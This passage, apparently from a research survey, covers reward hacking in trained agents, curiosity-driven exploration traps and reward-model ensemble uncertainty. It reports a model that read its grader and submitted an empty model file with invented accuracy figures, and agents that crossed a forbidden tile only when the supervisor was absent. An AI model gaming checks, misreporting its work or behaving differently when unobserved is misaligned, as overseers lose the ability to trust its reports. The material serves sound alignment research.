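Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 already trained models released in 2024 and 2025. The models had a shell, Python and access to files, and were given multi-step jobs such as extracting records from a large log or building a prediction model. Every job had an honest solution, but there were also shortcuts. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, which never loaded the prediction model the job required. R1-Zero submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Thaman used logs and hidden recomputation to identify such runs, so in the terms used here the benchmark finds exploits without reinforcing them.

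Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but had a rate of 0.6%. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, and the gap appeared in all four task families. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples.

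Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in all of their later training. The benchmark does not include their shared base model, so reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, or V3's examples may have suppressed shortcuts that the base model would already have taken. The comparison also cannot show which loopholes R1-Zero met in training or whether more exploration would have led it to more of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, treats the result as suggestive evidence about one model family.

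Two other results from the benchmark don't depend on assumptions about training history. Closing the loopholes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models completed the jobs. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, the measured exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero.

### Can too little exploration keep a policy on an exploit?

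More sampling can lead a policy to an exploit, but too little could also keep it there. Once an exploit fills most of a GRPO group, the group's average reward is close to the exploit's own reward. Another behaviour can then become more common only if it earns a higher reward than the exploit and the policy still produces it. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the judge accepted the leading exploit 61% of the time and a rival exploit 90% of the time, but the leading exploit persisted because the policy had stopped producing the rival. In three similar runs, the policy kept producing the rival, so continued variety did eventually displace the first exploit, but only with one that the judge accepted more often.

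In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) argue that too little exploration also keeps agents from finding the intended behaviour. They adapted *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based tasks for testing reinforcement learning agents, so that a language model could read each grid as text and choose moves. The agent trained on a visible proxy reward while they tracked a hidden gold reward. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks, with at most 50 moves per episode.

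In *Boat Race*, the agent should drive laps around a small track, and it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead moved back and forth over a single tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned a proxy reward of about 22 and a gold reward near 0. In *Absent Supervisor*, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the gold reward, but lowers the proxy reward only when a supervisor is present. The trained models took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Before training, the same models scored poorly on both rewards, with no comparable gap between them.

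Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, so it settles on the exploit before it has tried anything else. They tested several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A prompt that asks the model to value information, visit new areas and question the "obvious" move | More varied behaviour at first, then the same shortcut |
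| A record of the last 10 moves instead of 2 | The same shortcut |
| Credit for individual moves instead of whole episodes | The same behaviour |
| An entropy bonus of 0.01, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly | No change in the exploits |
| An entropy bonus of 0.1 | Incoherent output |

The exploration prompt and the longer record were tested only on *Absent Supervisor*. The prompt made the model slower to settle on the shortcut but did not stop it from doing so.

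The rewards in the two tasks offer a simpler explanation than a lack of exploration. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that in *Boat Race*, every move loses 1 point and entering an arrow tile correctly earns 3. A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 points, or half a point per move. Going back and forth over one tile earns 1 point every two moves, which is the same rate. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps without training on the task. Its gold reward was 48, but its proxy reward was 24, hardly more than the 22 that the exploit earned. So even if the smaller models had sampled whole laps, the proxy reward would have given them almost no reason to switch.

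*Absent Supervisor* is worse, because the exploit earns a higher proxy reward than the safe route. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task, reports that the shortcut earns a proxy reward of 47 and a gold reward of 17 when the supervisor is away, which happens half the time. The safe route is longer and each extra move subtracts a point, so its proxy reward must be below 47. A perfect explorer training on the proxy would learn to take the safe route under supervision and the shortcut otherwise.

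Çağatan and Zhao's results fit this account. Their successful runs at 7 billion parameters ended with a proxy reward of about 25 and a gold reward of about 10. At 14 billion parameters the rewards were about 40 and 25, although the researchers had to stop training before it had fully converged. Taking the shortcut every time would give an average proxy reward of 32, so the 14-billion-parameter model must often have taken the safe route when supervised. The gap between the two rewards was about 15 points at both sizes. A policy that crosses the forbidden tile in every unsupervised episode would produce this gap, because the hidden penalty of 30 points would apply half the time.

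A third task, *Island Navigation*, is a better test of whether too little exploration can trap a policy, because its proxy and gold rewards are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Most of the trained models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. This ended the episode quickly and avoided the penalty for wandering, so GRPO reinforced it. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points, far more than walking into the water, and one run with a 14-billion-parameter model learned to do it. The other policies failed because they did not sample this behaviour often enough to learn it.

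Even in this task, the smaller entropy bonus did not help. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that it varies individual words, whereas the agent needs to commit to a different route for many moves in a row. If a policy made each of eight necessary moves only one time in ten, it would complete the sequence once in 100 million attempts. A bonus that led the agent towards unfamiliar parts of the grid might do better, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test one. In *Absent Supervisor*, such a bonus could at most make the agent try both routes, and the shortcut would still earn more proxy reward whenever the supervisor was away.

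## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for novelty or surprise?

Researchers have tried bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places for decades in games, mazes and simulated robots, mostly on tasks that pay a reward only at the end. An agent that must cross nine rooms before it earns anything may never succeed by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy adds an intrinsic reward $r^i$, which the training program calculates from the agent's own experience, to the extrinsic reward $r^e$ for the task:

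$$r_t = r^e_t + \eta\, r^i_t$$

The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of the bonus. Researchers often call this kind of intrinsic reward curiosity.

### How curiosity rewards work

The most direct version trains a model to predict what the agent will see next, and pays the agent for the model's error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error

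$$r^i_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the current image, $a_t$ is the action, $f$ is the model's prediction and $\phi$ condenses the next image into a shorter list of features. The error is large in places the agent has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the model learns them.

Rewarding surprise works well in many games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the surprise bonus alone in 54 environments. Agents using features designed to capture what their actions affect outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict as play continues, and losing the last life brings back a familiar layout. The agent therefore learned to stay alive and break bricks without receiving the score. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, agents trained on the task reward alone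 never reached the goal, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Other methods measure novelty instead of surprise. The simplest gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. This has the same form as the UCB bonus. In a video game almost every image is new, so exact counts are useless. A *pseudo-count* replaces them with an estimate from a model that assigns a probability to each observation. If seeing an observation once more raises its probability from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the pseudo-count is $\rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$. A rise from 0.25 to 0.40 gives a count of 1, while a rise from 0.010 to 0.011 gives about 10. The second count is higher because the model changes its estimate less after seeing something familiar.

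Random network distillation (RND) trains a neural network $\hat g$ to match the output of a fixed network $g$ with random weights on the states the agent visits. The bonus is $\lVert g(s) - \hat g(s)\rVert^2$, which is small for states like those already seen. Ensemble disagreement trains several prediction models and uses the variance between their predictions as the bonus. For learning progress, the bonus is the drop in a model's prediction error after training, so an error that never shrinks gives no bonus.

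### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for raw prediction error has reason to stay with whatever is random. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version of this reward, which was proportional to the error, to 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) already proposed a different reward, based on the change in how reliable the agent's predictions were, and the agent sought situations in which it expected to learn something. Schmidhuber tested it in an artificial environment with random outcomes.

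The problem later became known through a thought experiment about a television showing random pictures. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, both with random features and with features trained to capture the effects of the agent's actions. In long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

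Features that track only what the agent can affect should filter out a television that flickers by itself, but they don't filter out the picture when the agent can change it with a remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions.

To see why the error never falls, suppose that the next picture has true probabilities $p$, that the model predicts $q$, and that the bonus is the surprisal, $-\log q$. The average bonus is then

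$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Training can bring the KL term to zero by making $q$ equal to $p$, but the entropy $H(p)$, which measures how random the pictures are, remains. With 1,024 equally likely channels, an agent with a perfect model still receives a reward of 10 bits for every press. An ordinary room gives a high reward at first and none once the agent has learned it, so the television becomes relatively more attractive as the agent learns about everything else.

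Burda and colleagues point out that this can happen even when nothing in the world is random. If a hidden timer determines when the picture changes, an agent that cannot see the timer can learn only the odds of a change. A model too simple to represent a regular pattern also keeps making errors, however often the agent watches it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard division of squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from the world, bias from the limits of the model, and variance from having too little data. Only variance is a reason to explore more, but the agent observes only the total error.

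They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the player drives a getaway car around mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. Leaving a maze and re-entering it moves the banks to random places. A curiosity-trained agent did this repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. A repaired agent explored more of the maze and scored less, so the game score was a misleading measure of exploration.

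### Repairs and what they achieve

Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise. Their model predicts the next observation $\hat s_{t+1}$ and also the variance $\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}$ it expects around that prediction. The bonus, averaged over the parts of the observation, is

$$r^i_t = (s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1})^2 - c\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}$$

with $c$ a chosen weight. On the television, the model learns to predict a large variance and the two terms roughly cancel. In a set of small room mazes, a noisy television greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited and hardly affected the repaired one. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, a television that showed random photographs also trapped agents trained with RND. RND has a fixed target for each picture, but if the supply of pictures is large enough, most of them are still new. The repair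 has its own weak spot, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge: variance estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar data, and exploration leads the agent to exactly such data.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewarding an agent only for what it still can't explain after seeing the outcome. Someone who bets on a six can't predict whether they will win, but once they know the roll, the rules explain the result, so further bets would teach them nothing about the game. The method learns a hidden variable from each outcome, corresponding to the roll in this example, and then reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this variable. The agent earns a bonus for the reconstruction error. A second term keeps the hidden variable independent of the state and action. Without it, the variable could copy the outcome, and the error would vanish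 even for things the agent had yet to learn. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, the method set a new exploration record when randomness was added and did as well as its predecessor in the ordinary version.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduced Learning Progress Monitoring, which returns to Schmidhuber's idea. A second network learns to predict the error the previous version of the prediction model would have made. The bonus is this expected old error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For a random picture the two are about equal, so the bonus is near zero. In a test with images of digits, some followed by a random digit and some by an exact copy, the bonus for both kinds reached zero after about 150 steps. With the variance-subtracting method this took about 400 steps, and until then the bonus was higher for the random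 images than for the predictable ones.

Hou and colleagues also tested exploration in *MountainCar*, a simple driving task, to which they added an action that froze the car and returned random observations. With this noise, the share of the task's states that the agent visited fell by 12% for learning progress, 33% for an ensemble, 39% for RND and 60% for the variance-subtracting method. Learning progress covered 77% of the states without noise and 67% with it, while the ensemble covered 91% and 61%. The difference between the two methods with noise was smaller than the variation between learning progress's own five runs. The ensemble's drop is still a useful warning, because in theory its members should all settle on the same average prediction for random data and stop disagreeing, but they may not have done so after limited training.

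A simple version of learning progress can also do badly. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid of 900 cells. Half of them always show the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a new random picture at every visit. The best possible guess for a random picture, grey everywhere, has an error of $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the half that it could learn:

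| Basis of the bonus | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned noise floor | 1.86 |

Four of the six bonuses did worse than moving at random. Random movement is unusually effective on this grid because there are no obstacles, so the table exaggerates how badly these bonuses would do in a real maze. The bonus based on the fall in error after one update did poorly because a single random picture gives a very noisy measure of progress. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the last row, trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each cell once learning has finished, and rewards only the error above that estimate. It therefore rewards progress the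 model can still make, unlike Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards progress the model has just made.

Even a good fix may perform only slightly better than no bonus. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent carry the television through a maze and watch it at any time. Its method stores past surprises in a memory and rewards only new kinds of surprise. This improved RND's performance by about 25% and reached an average task reward of 0.90. An agent with no bonus reached 0.85, and every other curiosity method tested scored below 0.85.

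### Novelty that has nothing to do with the task

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a noisy room delays two agents. One is an RND agent trained with the common algorithm PPO, and the other is a goal-conditioned agent with no novelty bonus. The goal-conditioned agent heads for states whose learned representations resemble the goal's, and training reduces that resemblance for places it has visited without finding the goal. Both agents had to cross a four-room maze in which one room had an extra coordinate that took a random value at every step.

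The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent did, even after finding the goal. It visited 91% of the cells in the expanded maze, while the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. The distraction mostly took up the RND agent's time, and the noise lowered the two agents' success rates by similar amounts. RND's rate fell by about 11% from 90%, and the goal-conditioned agent's fell by about 8% from 98%.

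In a second test, the agents could control the extra coordinate, but the start and the goal both lay at zero, so they had no reason to move along it. RND covered 65% of 1,331 cells and the goal-conditioned agent covered 40%. None of the fixes for noise would help here, because nothing was random and the agent could learn the new cells, even though they were irrelevant to the goal.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that better training can make this problem worse, because the policy that earns the most bonus can itself be at fault. The paper describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ring but turns off a display. Otherwise it can keep the display, which responds to button presses with digits and colours according to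 a random rule the agent already knows. Inspecting gives more information, because an agent that has inspected can simulate everything the display would have shown, while no amount of watching the display reliably reveals whether a silent alarm will ring later.

A count-based bonus still favours the display over any horizon of at least 64 steps. A hundred sightings of one symbol earn $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt{100} \approx 18.6$, while 25 sightings of each of four symbols earn about 34.6, so the bonus rewards variety even when the agent learns nothing from it. Rewards for surprise favour the display too. Viteri and colleagues also find that some rewards for changes in belief can give more reward for learning a little in several stages than for learning everything at once.

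### When the bonus competes with the task

A curiosity bonus is a proxy reward, since it stands in for useful exploration, and an agent can maximise it instead of doing the task. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. A television that gives a constant bonus $b$ per step is then worth $b/(1-0.99) = 100b$ to an agent that watches forever. Any bonus above 0.01 makes watching forever the best policy, even for an agent standing next to the goal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) treats the television as a source of reward that the agent controls, and compares it to tampering with a reward channel.

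In the same work's experiments, the highest-reward policy tampers once or twice per episode and still completes the task, but agents trained with PPO did not learn to complete it.

Milder versions of this problem occur without any television. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) observe in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that curiosity helps on hard exploration tasks, but that on easy ones the agent keeps exploring when it could already be collecting task reward, and ends up worse than an agent with no bonus. A simple response, described in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to reduce $\eta$ over time, but a fixed schedule does not adjust to whether the agent has found anything yet. Chen, Hong and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, treats the balance as a constrained optimisation problem and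 adjusts the weight automatically, suppressing the bonus when exploration is unnecessary and raising it when the task requires more.

Another approach uses a bonus that cannot change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping assigns each state a value $\Phi(s)$ and gives the agent a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum. If the final state has value zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Any bonus for entering a novel state is therefore offset later in the episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this idea to arbitrary bonuses, including curiosity rewards, and proves that the optimal policies stay the same. If the reward model is flawed, however, the preserved policy is the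 one that exploits the model's errors.

### What carries over to reward models

For a reward model, the equivalent of the noisy television is a pair of answers that divides labellers by taste, such as a short summary and a detailed one. If labellers split evenly, a reward model that correctly predicts 50% still has an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on each new label, however many labels the pair receives. If 95% of labellers prefer the first answer in a second pair but the reward model predicts only 60%, its average loss is about 0.53. A query rule that ranks pairs by prediction error would therefore choose the first pair, even though the reward model is wrong only about the second. Subtracting the loss that would remain under perfect prediction (0.69 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second) leaves 0 and about 0.33, which ranks the second pair higher.

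Labelling the first pair wastes labels but does no other harm. The reward model correctly gives the two answers equal scores, so there is no error for labellers to find or for the policy to exploit. An exploration bonus based on the same measure would do more damage, because it would reward the policy for producing divisive answers. Even then, the policy would be exploiting the bonus rather than an error in the reward model.

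The same repairs can be used when choosing which pairs to label for a reward model, but they could steer labellers away from a systematic failure. Suppose labellers consistently prefer correct proofs, but the reward model is too weak to recognise them and gives each proof in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Judging only by the model's errors, these labels look as random as labels that depend on taste, such as preferences between summaries. A method that estimates irreducible noise from those errors would therefore stop selecting proofs for labelling. Sending the same pair to several labellers would reveal the difference, because they would agree about the proofs and disagree about the summaries.

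Novelty bonuses based on visit counts or RND measure how often the policy has produced similar outputs, not whether anyone has judged them. With a frozen reward model, the bonus for a strange answer fades as the policy repeats it, but any inflated score remains. The bonus could therefore lead the policy to an exploit it would not otherwise have sampled, and the reward model's score could keep it there after the bonus has faded. Disagreement within an ensemble of frozen reward models does not fade with repetition.

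Most novel answers would not reveal a reward model failure. A policy can produce an almost unlimited number of different sequences of shuffled words. If the reward model already gives them low scores, a labeller who rejects them has found no error, and the label provides little information about answers that people might want. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in games partly because designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and progress often coincide. Nobody has arranged the possible answers in this way, and a strange answer is worth a labeller's time mainly when the reward model scores it highly or is unsure how to score it. The same concern applies to novelty rewards for models that search for harmful outputs.

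## Does a reward model's uncertainty show where it is wrong?

Query rules, exploration bonuses and uncertainty penalties all rest on the premise that uncertainty tends to go with error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* writes it as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\text{error}|\,\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among annotators, and $f$ rises with both. The way researchers train an ensemble doesn't guarantee this. The ensemble in that work consists of networks that estimate the long-run value of actions. If all of them learn from the same flawed reward, they can all produce the same wrong values.

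Researchers have tested the premise directly, by comparing uncertainty with error, and indirectly, by penalising uncertain answers and checking whether the policy improves.

### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made several copies of a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned each copy on human comparisons of summaries. To make the copies differ more, they trained each one on only a random half of the comparisons and counted those comparisons double.

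They then let an ensemble of models with 417 million parameters choose its own training data, up to 4,096 labels. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one of them by one of three rules:

- the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50
- the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member, a method called Thompson sampling

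None of the rules did significantly better than picking at random.

Bad uncertainty estimates were only one possible cause. The comparisons might all have been about equally informative, so that no rule for choosing among them could have helped much. To test the estimates separately, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 members. If disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared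 with 50% by chance.

The ensemble's probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. But a model can be well calibrated even if its uncertainty doesn't show where its errors are. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence to every prediction and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally uncertain about its right and wrong predictions.

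Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from relatively few comparisons, but it also limits how far the members can diverge. They did not test this explanation, and their experiments covered only small models and one task. A similar query rule had helped Christiano's group in most of their robot and Atari tasks, where the reward models did not start from a pretrained language model. Newer ways of modelling uncertainty have since brought larger gains with language models.

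### Penalising disagreement

An uncertainty penalty can work even if disagreement is a poor guide to error on ordinary comparisons. It only has to lower the scores of the extreme answers that a policy would otherwise exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an ensemble:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uw}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

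The last one, uncertainty-weighted scoring, subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rules treat three invented answers as follows:

| Answer | Members' scores | True value | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrates it | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| One member overrates it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
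| All members overrate it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that one member overrates above the accurately scored answer, while the two cautious rules rank it below. All three rules give their highest score to the answer that every member overrates, which is the worst of the three answers.

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are versions of a single formula,

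$$-\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The formula gives roughly the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and roughly the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. Uncertainty-weighted scoring with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$ is exact if the scores follow a bell curve and approximate otherwise. For the answer that one member overrates, with $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 0.72, while the approximation gives −0.2, which is lower than any member's score. The variance counts an unusually high score the same as an unusually low one, although only the low one is a warning. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% with five members. If all the members give the same score, the formula returns that score for every value of $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ cannot correct an error they all share.

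Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which caused almost no loss of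 gold reward. Eliminating overoptimization with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced the gold reward a lot.

These members also shared one pretrained model, but their disagreement helped here when it had been nearly useless for choosing labels, probably because the answers were different. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on summaries from an existing dataset. A policy trained against one reward model moves towards the answers that model overrates most, and other models often don't overrate those answers as much. Disagreement should therefore be larger and more informative on those answers. Later work also found that disagreement predicts an answer's quality only when the disagreement is large.

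### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the explanation about shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

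The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the one picking also rated its choices more highly than the other models did. Gleave and Irving were right that shared pretraining produces shared errors.

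Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better. With best-of-$n$ sampling and mean scoring, their chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for single reward models. During reinforcement learning, rank agreement between reward models fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, especially for models from different pretraining runs. This fits the idea that optimisation makes disagreement more informative.

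Eisenstein and colleagues found that the choice of scoring rule mattered less than Coste and colleagues had reported. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and the worst case did worse overall. One difference is that Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, while Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs differed sharply from the comparison data. They found five, and the ensembles prevented none of them:

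- In chat, about half of the answers came to contain lists. In the comparison data the figure was roughly 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, allowing for gaps, also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict its source.

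Policies trained against a single member of the ensemble changed in much the same ways as policies trained against the whole ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles. Disagreement among members measures uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

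Such an error can produce little disagreement. Suppose five reward models add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra 100 words, because slightly longer answers were slightly better in the data. A policy that adds 1,000 useless words gains an average of 10 points across the models, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Both numbers are ten times as large as they were at 100 words, so the disagreement has grown only in proportion to the inflated reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, uncertainty-weighted scoring would keep rewarding extra length until the answer was 20,000 words longer.

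The evaluator can also share the error. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators to judge the policies trained by reinforcement learning. One was a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. An experiment that measures success with a gold model similar to the ensemble can therefore make the ensemble look safer than it is.

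### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. In the simplest version of their model, member $j$'s error on an answer is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of one another. For an ensemble of $J$ members,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

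The shared error $c$ appears only in the first expression. Suppose $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ are both 1. With five members, the error of the mean has a variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If each member has the same total variance of 2 but none of it is shared, the error variance drops by two thirds to 0.4 and the disagreement doubles to 1.6. So an ensemble with more disagreement can be more accurate overall, even if disagreement about a particular answer is a warning about that answer.

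Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the part of the error that they do not share. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the members' errors, $J$ members are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, as in the first case above, five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the equivalent number stays below 2 however many are added. In an audit of real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

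No other statistic computed from the scores can recover $c$ either. Suppose every member gives long answers two extra points. Long answers may be two points better, or every member may overrate them by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any pattern of shared error, and conclude that detecting shared error requires outside evidence, such as labels, or further assumptions.

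When a search picks the answer with the highest mean score among $K$ answers, that score exceeds the answer's true value by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ bounds the variance of the mean's error. This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and it leaves aside any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. For 1,000 answers and the half-shared errors above, the bound is 4.1 with five members and 3.7 with infinitely many. With five members and no shared error, it is 2.4.

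A test on grade-school mathematics problems gives modest support for using an ensemble of judges. An ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and no other way of combining the scores reliably beat taking their mean. The evidence is weak because the small model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems.

Another model used as the outside evidence can also be unreliable. In the same work, the rank correlation between two judges kept outside the ensemble was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, where an independent check would be most useful.

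### Better ways of measuring uncertainty

Some disagreement within an ensemble does not reflect error. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so one member may score two answers 3 and 2 while another scores them −1 and −2. The difference is 1 in both cases, but the two scores for the first answer have a variance of 4. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same correction and notes that practitioners often overlook it.

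*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weights
- one policy trained directly on comparisons, run 20 times with different parts of its last hidden layer switched off at random
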